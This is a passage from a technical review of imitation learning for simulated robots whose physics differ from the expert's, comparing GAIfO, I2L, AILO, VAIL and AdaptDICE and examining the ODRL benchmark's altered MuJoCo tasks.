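Direct imitation is the harder test of an altered body because the learner has to deal with the expert's postures as well as its goal. In *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning*, Fangchen Liu and colleagues train the learner to follow the expert's sequence of states as closely as the learner's dynamics allow. SMODICE, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies state matching to recorded data and allows the expert to have a different body. It favours recorded transitions whose states resemble the expert's, so the learner's recordings need to include some of these.

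In such tests, it matters a good deal which part of the body changes. The half-length torso in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* interferes with the expert's postures much less than a half-length leg would. HalfCheetah's legs attach at the two ends of its torso. When the torso is level, its length doesn't affect the height of the hips, so the same torso height and joint angles put the feet at the same heights on both robots. When the torso tilts by 10 degrees, each end is 8.7 cm above or below the centre if the torso is one metre long, but only 4.3 cm if it is half a metre long. A foot that touches the ground on one robot would then be about 4 cm above or below ground level on the other.

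## How state matching fails, and what its repairs gain at one level of mismatch

If a walking robot's foot is 4 cm too high at every stride, a discriminator can use this small error to distinguish the learner from the expert. Adversarial imitation works only while the discriminator is sometimes wrong, because once it is always right, its reward no longer distinguishes better behaviour from worse. I2L and AILO are designed to prevent this by giving the learner a substitute expert that follows the learner's physics.

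### How the reward stops guiding the learner

If the learner's physics rule out the expert's transitions, GAIfO's training can break down as follows:

1. The learner's pairs never coincide with the expert's, whatever the policy does.
2. The discriminator finds a feature that separates them, such as how fast the torso loses upward speed in flight.
3. Its output approaches 1 on all the learner's data, so the reward $-\log D$ approaches zero for good and bad behaviour alike.
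4. Reinforcement learning makes actions with above-average returns more likely. If all returns are nearly equal, its updates are mostly noise.
5. The policy doesn't improve, so the next batch of data is just as easy to classify.

GAIfO in effect minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's distributions of transitions. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$ (about 0.69), when they don't overlap. Without overlap, it is therefore the same whether the learner missed the expert's transitions narrowly or by a long way.

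In the five-cell grid example, the divergence between the expert's pairs and the learner's is 0.69 for both the staircase and shuttling in the corner. The divergence between their single states is 0.19 for the staircase and 0.48 for shuttling, so the learner can use it to select the better behavior, the staircase.

A classifier of state pairs can ignore the second state, so the best one is at least as accurate as the best classifier of single states. Matching single states is therefore less prone to the failure, but the learner may still be unable to reach the expert's states.

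The two published comparisons between GAIL-S, which matches single states, and GAIfO don't show much benefit from GAIL-S under mismatch. In Gangwani and Peng's tests, GAIL-S outscored GAIfO on HalfCheetah by 892 with unchanged physics and by 1,157 at double density, so only 265 of the larger lead is specific to the mismatch. On Hopper, GAIL-S led by 9 with unchanged physics and trailed by 66 with tripled joint friction.

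A real discriminator may also fail to separate pairs that a perfect one would. At half gravity, Hopper's upward speed differs from the expert's by only 0.039 m/s after one step of flight from the same state. Suppose the discriminator's log-odds can change by at most 1 for each m/s. Even with its boundary halfway between the two speeds, it would give the learner's pair at most a 50.5% probability of being the learner's. With a limit of 100 per m/s, that probability could reach 88%. How steeply the discriminator's output can change therefore matters as much as whether the transition is strictly feasible.

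### I2L: the learner's best attempts as the expert

Indirect imitation learning (I2L) keeps a small buffer of the learner's own trajectories that come closest to the expert's states. The policy then imitates these trajectories instead of the expert.

To rank the trajectories, I2L uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the expert is always at one point and the learner is always at another, a distance $d$ away, the Wasserstein distance is $d$. It shrinks as the learner gets closer, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at 0.69 until the two coincide. I2L estimates the distance with a neural network $g$, called a critic:

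$$W_1 = \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{expert}}[g(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{buffer}}[g(s)],$$

where the slope of $g$ can be at most 1. The critic gives high values to states that are typical of the expert and rare in the buffer. Each round of training has six steps:

1. The policy runs in the learner environment and produces a few trajectories.
2. The critic trains on the expert's states and the buffer's states.
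3. The program scores each new trajectory by the critic's average value over its states.
4. A new trajectory replaces the worst one in the buffer if its score is higher.
5. An AIRL discriminator trains to distinguish the buffer's states and actions from the current policy's.
6. The policy trains on a reward equal to the log-odds that its behaviour came from the buffer.

Only the critic compares data from different physics, and I2L uses its values only to rank trajectories. The discriminator in step 5 compares the learner's own trajectories with each other, so its targets are always feasible for the learner. The learner's actions are also recorded, so I2L can use AIRL, which needs actions, even though the demonstration has none.

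Gangwani and Peng justify the substitution with a lower bound. Let $f$ be the reward-like function that AIRL learns, $L$ its steepest slope, and $\rho_E$ and $\tilde\rho$ the state-action distributions of the expert and the buffer. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[f] - L\,W_1(\rho_E,\tilde\rho).$$

AIRL would need the expert's actions to train on the left-hand side, but the right-hand side can be raised without them, by fitting $f$ to the buffer or moving the buffer closer to the expert.

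The program simplifies this by measuring distance only between states and by updating the buffer regardless of how its trajectories score under $f$. To check the bound, Gangwani and Peng trained separate experts in the learner environments and used the experts' actions to estimate both sides. The gap between the two sides generally narrowed during training.

The buffer held five trajectories in the main tests. On HalfCheetah at half gravity, a buffer of one trajectory also worked well, and a buffer of 50 did little harm. A more basic limitation is that I2L can only promote behaviour the policy has already produced. If none of the policy's early attempts come near the expert's states, the buffer contains nothing worth imitating.

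### How much of I2L's lead comes from the mismatch

Gangwani and Peng recorded one demonstration of 1,000 states for each of four robots under default physics. They then changed one parameter at a time in the learner environment, halving gravity, doubling body density or tripling joint friction. They averaged each result over eight seeds.

The paper's text highlights two of GAIL-S's worst failures. With double density on HalfCheetah, GAIL-S's return fell from 5,974 to 923, while I2L's fell from 5,240 to 3,975. With triple joint friction on Hopper, GAIL-S fell from 2,130 to 810 and I2L from 2,751 to 2,084. I2L kept 76% of its original return in both cases, while GAIL-S kept 15% on HalfCheetah and 38% on Hopper.

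Gangwani and Peng report GAIfO's scores in every setting, so we can calculate I2L's mismatch-specific gain over it. On HalfCheetah with unchanged physics, I2L scored 5,240 and GAIfO 5,082, a lead of 158. At half gravity, they scored 4,155 and 1,518, a lead of 2,637. Subtracting the first lead from the second gives a mismatch-specific gain of 2,479. The table shows I2L's lead in each setting, with the mismatch-specific gain in brackets.

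| Robot | Unchanged physics | Half gravity | Double density | Triple joint friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 158 | 2,637 (+2,479) | 4,209 (+4,051) | 2,671 (+2,513) |
| Walker2d | 985 | 552 (−433) | 1,610 (+625) | −33 (−1,018) |
| Hopper | 630 | 883 (+253) | 1,559 (+929) | 1,208 (+578) |
| Ant | −132 | 1,023 (+1,155) | −348 (−216) | 765 (+897) |

The gain is positive in nine of the twelve settings. To average across robots, we divide each figure by the expert's return. I2L's average lead is then 24 percentage points under mismatch and 8 with unchanged physics, so 16 points are specific to the mismatch. Looking only at the altered settings would overestimate by about half how much I2L helps with mismatch.

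I2L looks worst on Walker2d, where its lead over GAIfO is smaller at half gravity than with unchanged physics, and it has no lead at triple friction. This is partly because GAIfO scored higher with triple friction (3,858) than with unchanged physics (3,122). Stiffer joints may make this robot easier to balance, or GAIfO's score with unchanged physics may have been low by chance.

The paper's table has no error bars, and each gain combines the errors of four averages. If returns varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 800, which is plausible for this robot, each eight-seed average would have a standard error of about 280, and the gain would have a standard error of about 570. Chance could then easily explain Walker2d's loss of 433 at half gravity, but not HalfCheetah's gains.

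HalfCheetah's gains can't come from staying upright, because its episodes never end early. On Hopper at double density, GAIfO scored 440, which means it usually fell before the halfway point. I2L scored 1,999, of which at most 1,000 was for staying healthy, so at least about half came from moving forwards.

The results on Ant are less convincing. Ant's default reward also includes 1 point for each healthy step, so an ant that stood still for a full episode would collect about 1,000. At half gravity, GAIfO scored 594 and I2L scored 1,617. With triple friction, GAIfO scored 380 and I2L scored 1,145. Much of I2L's gain could come from not falling over.

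Gangwani and Peng also ran GAIL and AIRL with the expert's actions, and both generally did worse than I2L despite the extra information. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which infers the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, reached high returns only on Ant, with unchanged physics and at double density.

### AILO: an advisor for the expert's states

Advisor-augmented imitation learning from observations (AILO) trains a second policy, the advisor, to choose the action that takes the learner from a given expert state as close as possible to the expert's next state. The learner doesn't have to produce a good trajectory first.

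An obvious objective for the advisor would be to maximise the log-probability of its transitions under the expert's distribution. But if the learner can't reproduce a transition, its probability is zero and the logarithm is $-\infty$ for every action. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng therefore use a score that declines gradually, from a method called random expert distillation. A network $f_\theta$ trains on the expert's transitions to copy the outputs of a fixed network $f_{\tilde\theta}$ with random parameters. The two networks agree on transitions like the expert's and disagree increasingly on others. The score is

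$$r(s,s') = \exp\!\left(-\lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(s,s') - f_{\tilde\theta}(s,s')\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. It is close to 1 for the expert's own transitions. When Gangwani, Zhou and Peng added noise to the next states, the score fell gradually as the noise grew, so a near miss earns more than a bad one.

The advisor is useful only in the expert's states and can't control the robot by itself. The learner therefore trains by adversarial imitation to match pairs of expert states and advisor actions, and also learns to return to the expert's states when it leaves them. In the grid example, the advisor moves right or up from each diagonal cell, and the learner adds the move that brings it back to the diagonal. This second stage accounts for much of the performance. On Walker2d at double mass, the advisor alone reached 7% of the expert's return and the learner reached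 50%. On Hopper at half gravity, the advisor reached 66% and the learner 84%.

Training the advisor directly would require placing the robot in each expert state, which is easy in a simulator but not outside one. AILO instead reuses the learner's practice data and weights each sample by

$$\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_a(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)},$$

where $\pi_a$ is the advisor and $\pi$ the learner. A classifier estimates the first ratio. The weights are high in states that the expert visits much more often than the learner. If the learner rarely comes near the expert's states, a few samples dominate the training and the advisor's updates become unreliable.

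AILO's target may also be impossible to match completely. Burnwal and colleagues set out the Bellman flow constraints, which a state-action distribution must satisfy for any policy to produce it. The constraints require that a policy visit each state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there, allowing for the discount. The grid target contains only diagonal cells, and no series of horizontal and vertical moves stays on them. The learner can still reproduce the target's individual state-action pairs, so a discriminator can't distinguish some of the learner's behavior from the target. I2L's buffer always satisfies the constraints because it consists of real trajectories from the learner environment, but it is limited to what the learner has already done.

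### AILO against VAIL and I2L

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng added Humanoid to the four earlier robots and tested AILO with double mass, half gravity and double joint friction. The friction change is milder than the tripling in the I2L tests. They averaged results over six seeds per setting and used the same reinforcement learning code and discriminator architecture for AILO, GAIfO and VAIL.

VAIL is a state-matching method that Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its discriminator converts each state into a noisy code, and a penalty limits how much information the code can carry. Similar states produce overlapping codes, so the discriminator can't rely on tiny differences. VAIL differs from GAIfO both by comparing single states and by restricting the discriminator, so its lead over GAIfO doesn't show which of these helps.

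The table gives each method's return as a percentage of the return the expert got in its own environment. The last column gives the reference return on the same scale.

| Robot and change | GAIfO | VAIL | I2L | AILO | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, double mass | 34 | 49 | 59 | 57 | 67 |
| HalfCheetah, double joint friction | 41 | 65 | 80 | 82 | 106 |
| HalfCheetah, half gravity | 52 | 31 | 48 | 63 | 78 |
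| Walker2d, double mass | 13 | 34 | 56 | 50 | 72 |
| Walker2d, double joint friction | 50 | 78 | 64 | 78 | 113 |
| Walker2d, half gravity | 86 | 81 | 76 | 81 | 93 |
| Hopper, double mass | 44 | 50 | 67 | 67 | 65 |
| Hopper, double joint friction | 79 | 78 | 78 | 77 | 76 |
| Hopper, half gravity | 70 | 75 | 70 | 84 | 86 |
| Ant, double mass | 69 | 55 | 48 | 65 | 104 |
| Ant, double joint friction | 9 | 14 | 17 | 19 | 83 |
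| Ant, half gravity | 3 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 75 |
| Humanoid, double mass | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 48 |
| Humanoid, double joint friction | 57 | 65 | 33 | 78 | 71 |
| Humanoid, half gravity | 18 | 15 | 45 | 26 | 32 |
| Average | 42 | 47 | 51 | 56 | 78 |

AILO has the highest average and is best or joint best in eight settings, but its average is only 5 points above I2L's. Excluding the Humanoid setting with double joint friction reduces that lead to 2 points.

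AILO leads VAIL by 9 points on average. The two tie on Walker2d with double joint friction and at half gravity. On Hopper with double joint friction, all four methods are within 2 points of each other and slightly above the reference return, so this setting can't be used to rank them. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations over the six runs, AILO's lead over VAIL exceeds 2.5 standard errors in seven of the fifteen settings. Its 16-point lead on Walker2d at double mass falls below that threshold because both methods varied widely between runs.

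The comparison between VAIL and GAIfO only partly fits the theory that matching state pairs fails when transitions are infeasible. VAIL leads by 6 points on average at double mass and by 13 at double joint friction, but trails by 5 at half gravity, the only one of these changes that makes some transitions infeasible however strong the motors are. That deficit comes almost entirely from HalfCheetah, and the two methods are about level on the other four robots. One possible explanation is that the gravity error in each step is too small for these discriminators to exploit. They were all trained with a gradient penalty, which discourages the steep changes in output needed to separate such similar inputs.

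Gangwani, Zhou and Peng acknowledge that neither AILO nor its baselines made much progress on Ant at half gravity or Humanoid at double mass. A policy trained on the true reward reached 75% and 48% of the expert's return, respectively, so a much better gait was possible in both settings. The 7% on Humanoid is a return of about 680. This suggests that the humanoid fell after about 130 of the 1,000 steps, since it earns roughly 5 per step for staying up.

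At half gravity, Ant scored below the roughly 17% it would have earned by standing still. AILO's final score on Ant with double joint friction was 19%, also about what a motionless ant would earn, although Gangwani, Zhou and Peng list that setting among those where AILO learned noticeably faster.

Humanoid at half gravity fails differently. Standing still for a full episode would score about 52%, and neither the imitators nor the reference policy reached that. I2L scored 45%, well above the reference policy's 32%, so the reference policy had probably not finished learning and can't be used as an upper bound on performance in this test.

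BCO trailed AILO in every setting except Ant at half gravity and at double mass. At half gravity both failed, with BCO reaching 6% of the expert's return and AILO 2%. At double mass BCO reached 73%, the best result of any imitator. BCO and GAIfO also did well in that setting in the I2L tests. These results fit the earlier suggestion that Ant's expert uses less torque than it has available. If the expert's transitions remain feasible at double mass, an inverse dynamics model can find the larger torques they require, and the learner doesn't need a substitute expert.

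### A stronger baseline two years later

GAIfO and I2L appear in both papers, which share eight settings: four robots, each at half gravity and at double density or mass. Dividing by the expert's return in each paper gives these averages:

| Change | Paper | GAIfO | I2L | I2L's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half gravity | I2L (2020) | 32% | 54% | 22 points |
| Half gravity | AILO (2022) | 53% | 52% | −1 point |
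| Double density or mass | I2L (2020) | 23% | 52% | 29 points |
| Double density or mass | AILO (2022) | 40% | 58% | 18 points |

I2L's results are similar in both papers, but GAIfO scored about 20 points higher in the later one, and I2L's lead at half gravity disappeared. GAIfO improved even though the later demonstrations had only 50 transitions per robot instead of a 1,000-state trajectory.

The later experiments used a gradient penalty and a reinforcement learning method that rewards varied behaviour, and Gangwani, Zhou and Peng tuned the baselines' settings by grid search. Any of these could have helped GAIfO. The experts also differed, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, much of I2L's original advantage at half gravity most likely came from a poorly regularised baseline, while its advantage at double density has held up better.

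The later paper doesn't report results for these methods with unchanged physics in every setting, so we can't recalculate the mismatch-specific gain. In the I2L tests, that gain averaged 14 points at half gravity. For the gain to be as large in the later tests, where I2L trailed GAIfO by 1 point, I2L would have to trail by about 15 points with unchanged physics. AILO's mismatch-specific gain is equally uncertain, because Gangwani, Zhou and Peng compare AILO with GAIfO under unchanged physics only on Walker2d, as the starting point for a test of increasing mismatch.

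### Newer methods, different mismatches

Newer methods are hard to compare with these results because recent papers tend to test other kinds of mismatch. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) changes the robot's link lengths and joint ranges. Its method, GUITAR, speeds up learning by starting some practice episodes from states that a policy within the learner's abilities can reach. Like I2L and AILO, it relies on behaviour that is possible for the learner. Guo and colleagues do test MOBODY at half gravity, but they train it on recorded actions and rewards, so its scores aren't comparable with those of a state-only imitator.

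The method closest to GAIfO is EF-GAIfO, from *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*. It still imitates the real expert, and it estimates feasibility with a network trained to compress and reconstruct the robot's own transitions. If the network reconstructs a demonstrated transition poorly, that transition is probably outside the robot's experience. EF-GAIfO converts the reconstruction error into a weight between 0 and 1 and uses it in training the discriminator. As the robot gains experience, more of the demonstrations receive a high weight.

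In one test, the learner was a point with a speed limit. The demonstrations followed nearly the same path at two speeds, one of them too fast for the learner. After 100 rounds of training, the average weight was 0.14 for the feasible demonstrations and 0.02 for the too-fast ones. After 3,000 rounds, the weights were 0.92 and 0.14. Over 20 seeds, the point reached its goal in 90% of trials with EF-GAIfO and 15% with GAIfO.

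The method also worked on a physical Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to approach an object and pick it up. The demonstrations came from people and, by design, included movements too fast or tilted too far for the robot. EF-GAIfO succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and GAIfO in 6. The learned policy sent speed and tilt commands to an existing walking controller, so unlike the MuJoCo imitators, it didn't have to learn the torques for walking.

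These leads are much larger than AILO's, but the task is easier in one important way, because both sets of demonstrations mix feasible and infeasible movements and the program can favour the feasible ones. At half gravity, every airborne transition in the demonstrations is infeasible, so reweighting them can't give the learner a flight it can copy.

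## A shared set of test tasks: the ODRL benchmark

Two papers that both raise joint friction may raise it by different amounts. Gangwani and his co-authors tripled it for I2L and doubled it for AILO. Researchers who tested rewards on an ant with impaired legs also built different ants. Research on reinforcement learning across different physics had the same problem. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *ODRL* that recent papers often built their own altered environments, so a lead in one paper was weak evidence that the method was the best available. They released a common set of altered environments with recorded data and baseline programs.

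ODRL stands for off-dynamics reinforcement learning, in which a learner uses plentiful data from a source environment to do well in a target environment where data is scarce. DARAIL addresses this kind of problem. In an imitation test, the source would be the expert environment and the target the learner environment.

### Earlier collections

Lyu and colleagues compare ODRL with seven earlier task collections. By their account, only Gym-extensions (2017) and CARL (2021) change the physics but not the task. Some Gym-extensions tasks resemble ODRL's, but the collection is meant for training on many tasks at once and includes no recorded data.

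CARL changes the environment's "context", such as its dynamics or reward, between episodes, so it has one changing environment instead of separate source and target environments. A researcher could fix one context for the expert and another for the learner, but different papers would probably choose different pairs. CARL also has no recorded data, so each paper would need its own demonstrations.

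D4RL is a public collection of recordings for reinforcement learning, but it has only one version of each environment. ODRL uses D4RL's recordings as its source data and adds altered target environments.

### Eighty altered walking tasks

The source robots are the default Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each target environment changes one property:

| Change | Levels | Tasks per robot |
|---|---|---|
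| Contact friction | 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times the original | 4 |
| Gravity | 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times the original | 4 |
| Kinematic shift | easy, medium or hard, for either of two joints or sets of joints | 6 |
| Morphology shift | easy, medium or hard, for either of two body parts | 6 |

That makes 20 tasks per robot and 80 in total. Each task has a published model file and a name that identifies the change, such as "hopper-kinematic-footjnt-medium", so two research groups can be sure they are using the same robot.

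The easy, medium and hard kinematic levels generally leave a joint with 80%, 50% and 20% of its original range. Hopper's leg joint can normally bend through 150 degrees, and the three levels reduce this to 120, 75 and 30. If an expert never bends this joint more than 60 degrees, the learner can copy all of its postures at both the easy and medium levels, and only the hard level might exclude some.

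The morphology levels are less uniform:

| Robot | Body part | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | front two legs, or all four | 0.8× | 0.5× | 0.2× |
| HalfCheetah | torso | 0.8× | 0.5× | 0.2× |
| Hopper | foot | 0.8× | 0.6× | 0.4× |
| Hopper | torso | 1.5× | 2× | 2.5× |
| Walker2d | lower leg | 0.8× | 0.5× | 0.2× |
| Walker2d | torso | 1.5× | 2× | 2.5× |

HalfCheetah's thighs also have three levels. "Medium" can mean a leg segment half its original length or a torso twice its original size. When Walker2d's lower leg shrinks, its thigh grows to compensate, so the hips probably stay near their original height. Ant's legs are shortened without any such compensation.

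The mass changes unevenly as well. In the model files, Ant's outer leg segments get shorter but keep their thickness, so at constant density a half-length segment has a little over half its original mass. Hopper's foot shrinks in both length and thickness, so at the medium level it has about 22% of its original mass. An average over "medium morphology shifts" therefore combines quite different physical problems.

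ODRL also has 18 tasks in which an unaltered ant navigates a changed maze. In another 24 tasks, a robotic hand with restricted joints or shortened fingers opens a door, hammers a nail, twirls a pen or moves a ball.

### How much data the learner gets

The source and target can each be "online", meaning that the learner can practise there, or "offline", meaning that it has only recordings. Lyu and colleagues used these amounts of data in their own experiments:

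| Source | Target | Data from the source | Data from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| online | online | 1,000,000 steps of practice | 100,000 steps of practice |
| offline | online | D4RL recordings | 100,000 steps of practice |
| online | offline | 500,000 steps of practice | 5,000 recorded transitions |
| offline | offline | D4RL recordings | 5,000 recorded transitions |

For Hopper, 5,000 transitions amount to 40 seconds of movement, or five full episodes. The number is deliberately small because, with much more target data, existing methods could learn a good policy from that data alone. The target recordings are of random, medium or expert quality. The medium recordings come from a partly trained policy with roughly a third to a half of the expert's performance.

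Lyu and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds, but the reported spread doesn't show how much a result depends on which 5,000 transitions the learner received. Won and colleagues state that they used the same target recordings for every seed. With only a few episodes of data, a different sample could change the score considerably.

### What the first comparison found

Running every method on every task would have taken too much computation, so the main comparison covers 16 of the 80 walking tasks, plus four mazes and four hand tasks. The walking tasks use Ant and Walker2d, with either friction or gravity set to 0.5 or 5 times its original value, or one of the other two changes applied at the medium or hard level.

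No method did best on every task, and none made meaningful progress in the mazes. PAR did best on the walking tasks. It trains a network on target data to predict an encoded version of the next state, then lowers the reward of each source transition in proportion to the squared prediction error, so that the policy avoids movements that don't fit the target's physics. But PAR failed on the hand tasks, where DARC, the corrected-reward method that DARAIL builds on, was among the best. DARC struggled on an ant with four half-length legs.

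Some of these failures may come from poor tuning. Lyu and colleagues generally used one set of hyperparameters per method for all tasks, and they acknowledge that this partly explains some of the low scores. For instance, they multiplied PAR's penalty by 0.1 for both a walking robot and a hand, although the two tasks have very different rewards. The comparison therefore shows that no method works on every task without adjustment, but a method tuned for each task still might.

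In another result, a learner that ignored the difference between the environments often did well. This baseline trains SAC on the combined data without correcting for the change in physics. In effect, it learns for a world in which an action sometimes has its source effect and sometimes its target effect. This is harmful only when it changes which action looks best. Suppose action A leads to states worth 100 in the source and 60 in the target, while action B leads to states worth 75 in both. With equal weights, A is worth 80 on average, so the policy wrongly prefers it to B. If A were worth only 40 in the target, its average would be 70 and the policy would correctly choose B.

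The baseline also gives the target more weight than "combined data" suggests, because half of each training batch comes from the source and half from the target. Since the source supplies ten times as much data, each target transition is used about ten times as often as each source transition. With a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions, the factor is 200. A new method needs to beat this baseline before a good score can be credited to its correction for mismatch.

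On many tasks, methods learned worse target policies from source recordings of experts than from recordings of weaker policies. A likely reason is that experts visit a narrow range of states, and the learner ends up outside that range under different physics. Recordings of weaker policies cover more of the states it needs to recover from.

The benchmark paper shows these results only in charts, but Won and colleagues list half-gravity scores for a similar baseline, IQL trained on recordings from both environments. Adding expert recordings to medium-quality source data barely changed its normalised score on HalfCheetah, from 39.6 to 38.6. The score rose from 11.2 to 19.1 on Hopper and from 28.1 to 39.9 on Walker2d. The standard deviations on Walker2d were about 13, so with five seeds that increase could be chance. Expert source data therefore helps sometimes, but not reliably.

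This matters for imitation because the demonstrations normally come only from an expert. If narrow coverage limits reinforcement learning here, an imitator has the same problem and also has no reward to guide it once it leaves the expert's states.

Lyu and colleagues also found that performance in the source does not predict performance in the target. VGDF, which keeps only the source transitions whose next states have about the value it expects in the target, did well in the target but poorly in the source, while DARC did the opposite. The evidence is limited to learning curves on two tasks, Ant at half friction and Walker2d with a restricted foot joint, but it agrees with the DARAIL tests, where DARC's policies often collapsed in the target. A researcher who chooses a version of a policy by its source score may therefore pick one that fails in the target.

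### From reinforcement learning to imitation

ODRL was designed for learners that receive a reward, and its methods depend on that reward. DARC and PAR adjust the source reward. RIFT, by Won and colleagues, divides transitions into low-reward and high-reward groups, learns how the two differ in the source, and applies that difference to low-reward target transitions to create new training data. An imitation test would have to withhold the reward from the learner in both environments and use it only to score the finished policy.

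The test would also need demonstrations, which could come from D4RL's expert recordings of the default robots, with the actions removed for state-only methods. But these datasets contain about a million transitions, while the I2L and AILO tests used between 50 and 1,000 states per robot. The benchmark would need to set a much smaller number of transitions and specify which trajectories to use.

ODRL's target recordings are harder to reuse. The expert recordings show a gait that already works under the learner's physics, so an imitator can copy it and largely avoid the mismatch. The medium recordings came from a policy trained on the target reward, so they indirectly contain information about that reward. Random recordings avoid both problems, but even methods that were given the reward rarely got meaningful scores with them.

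Letting the imitator practise in the target environment would be a cleaner test. ODRL allows only 100,000 steps, while imitators such as I2L and AILO often practise for millions. An imitation version of ODRL would need a higher limit, or it would mainly measure how fast each method learns.

All 80 tasks change the physics, so researchers can't use the standard task list to tell how much of a method's lead is specific to the mismatch. Adding the default robot as a target would easily fix this. ODRL already supplies the random and expert returns for every task, which researchers need to calculate normalised scores.

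ODRL has no setting without target data, so it doesn't cover strict policy transfer.

### AdaptDICE on two ODRL tasks

Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, test an imitation method, AdaptDICE, on two ODRL tasks, Hopper at twice normal gravity and Ant at a tenth of normal friction. AdaptDICE learns entirely from recordings, which consist of a large source dataset, at least one expert trajectory from the target, including the actions, and a larger set of unlabelled target trajectories of mixed quality.

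The method works as follows:

1. A discriminator learns to distinguish the target expert's states and actions from the rest of the target data. Its output gives a substitute reward, the logarithm of how much more often a state-action pair occurs in the expert data than in the whole set.
2. Two networks learn to translate target states and actions into source ones. The program trains them so that a value function learned in the source gives consistent predictions along the target trajectories.
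3. The program estimates how useful each target action is to imitate, once from the translated source knowledge ($w_{\text{src}}$) and once from the target data alone ($w_{\text{tar}}$).
4. The policy clones the actions in the target data, giving each one the weight

$$w = \beta\,w_{\text{src}} + (1-\beta)\,w_{\text{tar}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\Delta_{\text{tar}}}{\Delta_{\text{src}}+\Delta_{\text{tar}}},$$

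where $\Delta_{\text{src}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{tar}}$ are the average errors of the two estimates. If the source estimate's error is three times as large as the target estimate's, $\beta$ is 0.25 and the source gets a quarter of the weight.

Calculating these errors requires the correct weights, which are unknown during training, so Chu and colleagues use the latest target estimate instead. $\Delta_{\text{tar}}$ then measures how much the target estimate changed since the previous update, not how wrong it is. As training settles, this change shrinks and $\beta$ tends to fall, even if the estimate has settled on a wrong value.

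Chu and colleagues report that AdaptDICE consistently outperformed the baseline methods on the two ODRL tasks. They show learning curves but don't give final scores or say how much data each method received. Their main experiments do show the sizes of its leads, but those experiments don't use ODRL, and their target robots have extra limbs. The baselines there include SMODICE, the state-matching method for recorded data, and IGDF+IQLearn, which selects useful source data before imitating. A third baseline, GWIL, scored far lower on all three walking robots. The table shows average returns over five seeds.

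| Target robot | AdaptDICE | AdaptDICE with target weights only | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper with an extra thigh | 2,290 ± 329 | 2,534 ± 200 | SMODICE, 2,047 ± 53 |
| Ant with a fifth leg | 3,673 ± 451 | 3,922 ± 247 | SMODICE, 86 ± 31 |
| HalfCheetah with an extra back leg | 4,171 ± 2,659 | −2 ± 2 | IGDF+IQLearn, 2,180 ± 2,422 |

Combining knowledge from the source and target robots clearly helped AdaptDICE only on HalfCheetah. On Hopper and Ant, it did no better than the version that ignored the source, so transfer between the robots can't explain its large lead over SMODICE on Ant. That lead more likely comes from making better use of a small amount of target data. SMODICE's return on that ant rose from 86 to 5,468 when it received ten labelled expert trajectories and 800 others, although its results varied widely between seeds.

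The ODRL test also uses the Hopper and Ant robots, but Chu and colleagues don't report results there for a target-only version, which ignores the source. AdaptDICE's lead in that test could have the same explanation. Running the target-only version on both tasks would settle this and take little compute.

This is an easier form of the problem than the I2L and AILO tests. At twice normal gravity, a Hopper learner that sees only the default expert has to discover a new gait, while AdaptDICE has a recording of one. In the main Hopper experiment, AdaptDICE's target data included 11 expert trajectories, one labelled and ten unlabelled. At full length, these would contain 11,000 transitions, more than twice the total target data that ODRL allows. The target expert may still be a poor example to imitate, as Jiang and colleagues' Hopper expert was at double gravity.

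### Different papers, different subsets

A shared benchmark makes two papers comparable only if they run the same tasks. So far, researchers have chosen quite different ones:

| Tests | Robots | Gravity | Contact friction | Kinematic shift | Morphology shift | Tasks out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, main comparison | Ant, Walker2d | 0.5×, 5× | 0.5×, 5× | medium, hard | medium, hard | 16 |
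| Won and colleagues | all four | 0.5× | 0.5× | none | medium | 12 |
| Chu and colleagues | Hopper, Ant | 2×, Hopper only | 0.1×, Ant only | none | none | 2 |

The last two have no task in common. Won and colleagues took their subset from two earlier papers, which let them reuse published baseline scores. Reusing scores is safer here than it was for Ni and colleagues with the disabled ant, because ODRL fixes the model files and target recordings. But the training can still differ. The copied scores come from policies trained for a million updates, while Lyu and colleagues used 500,000 when both datasets were recordings.

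The choice of levels also affects which physical problem a paper studies. For example, a test at half gravity alone can't show how a method handles the torque limit. Guo and colleagues tested MOBODY at all four levels of gravity and friction. On Walker2d, plain IQL looked like a respectable baseline at half friction but collapsed at five times the friction, which a test at half friction alone would have missed.

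Total scores don't show these choices. Won and colleagues report summed normalised scores across 24 combinations of robot, change and source data, all at half gravity or the medium morphology shift. RIFT scored 1,318.7 and STC, the strongest baseline, scored 1,045.3, which are averages of about 55 and 44 points. RIFT had the highest average in 16 of the 24 combinations, but some of those leads are much more certain than others. With medium-quality source data at half gravity, it led STC by 17 points on Hopper, about four standard errors. On HalfCheetah it led by 5 points, or 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

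## How the gains change with the severity of the mismatch

Most of the comparisons so far used a single perturbation level, such as half gravity. A method that corrects for mismatched dynamics should help little when the mismatch is slight, and every method may fail when it is extreme. To test this, researchers need to measure severity, and they nearly always use the perturbation level itself, which can be a poor measure.

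### Four measures of severity

- The parameter ratio is the learner's value divided by the expert's, such as 0.5 for half gravity. It can be read from the model files without running anything.
- The transfer loss is the share of its return that the expert's policy loses when it runs unchanged in the learner environment. It indicates how unsuitable the expert's actions have become.
- The infeasible share is the proportion of demonstrated transitions that are infeasible for the learner.
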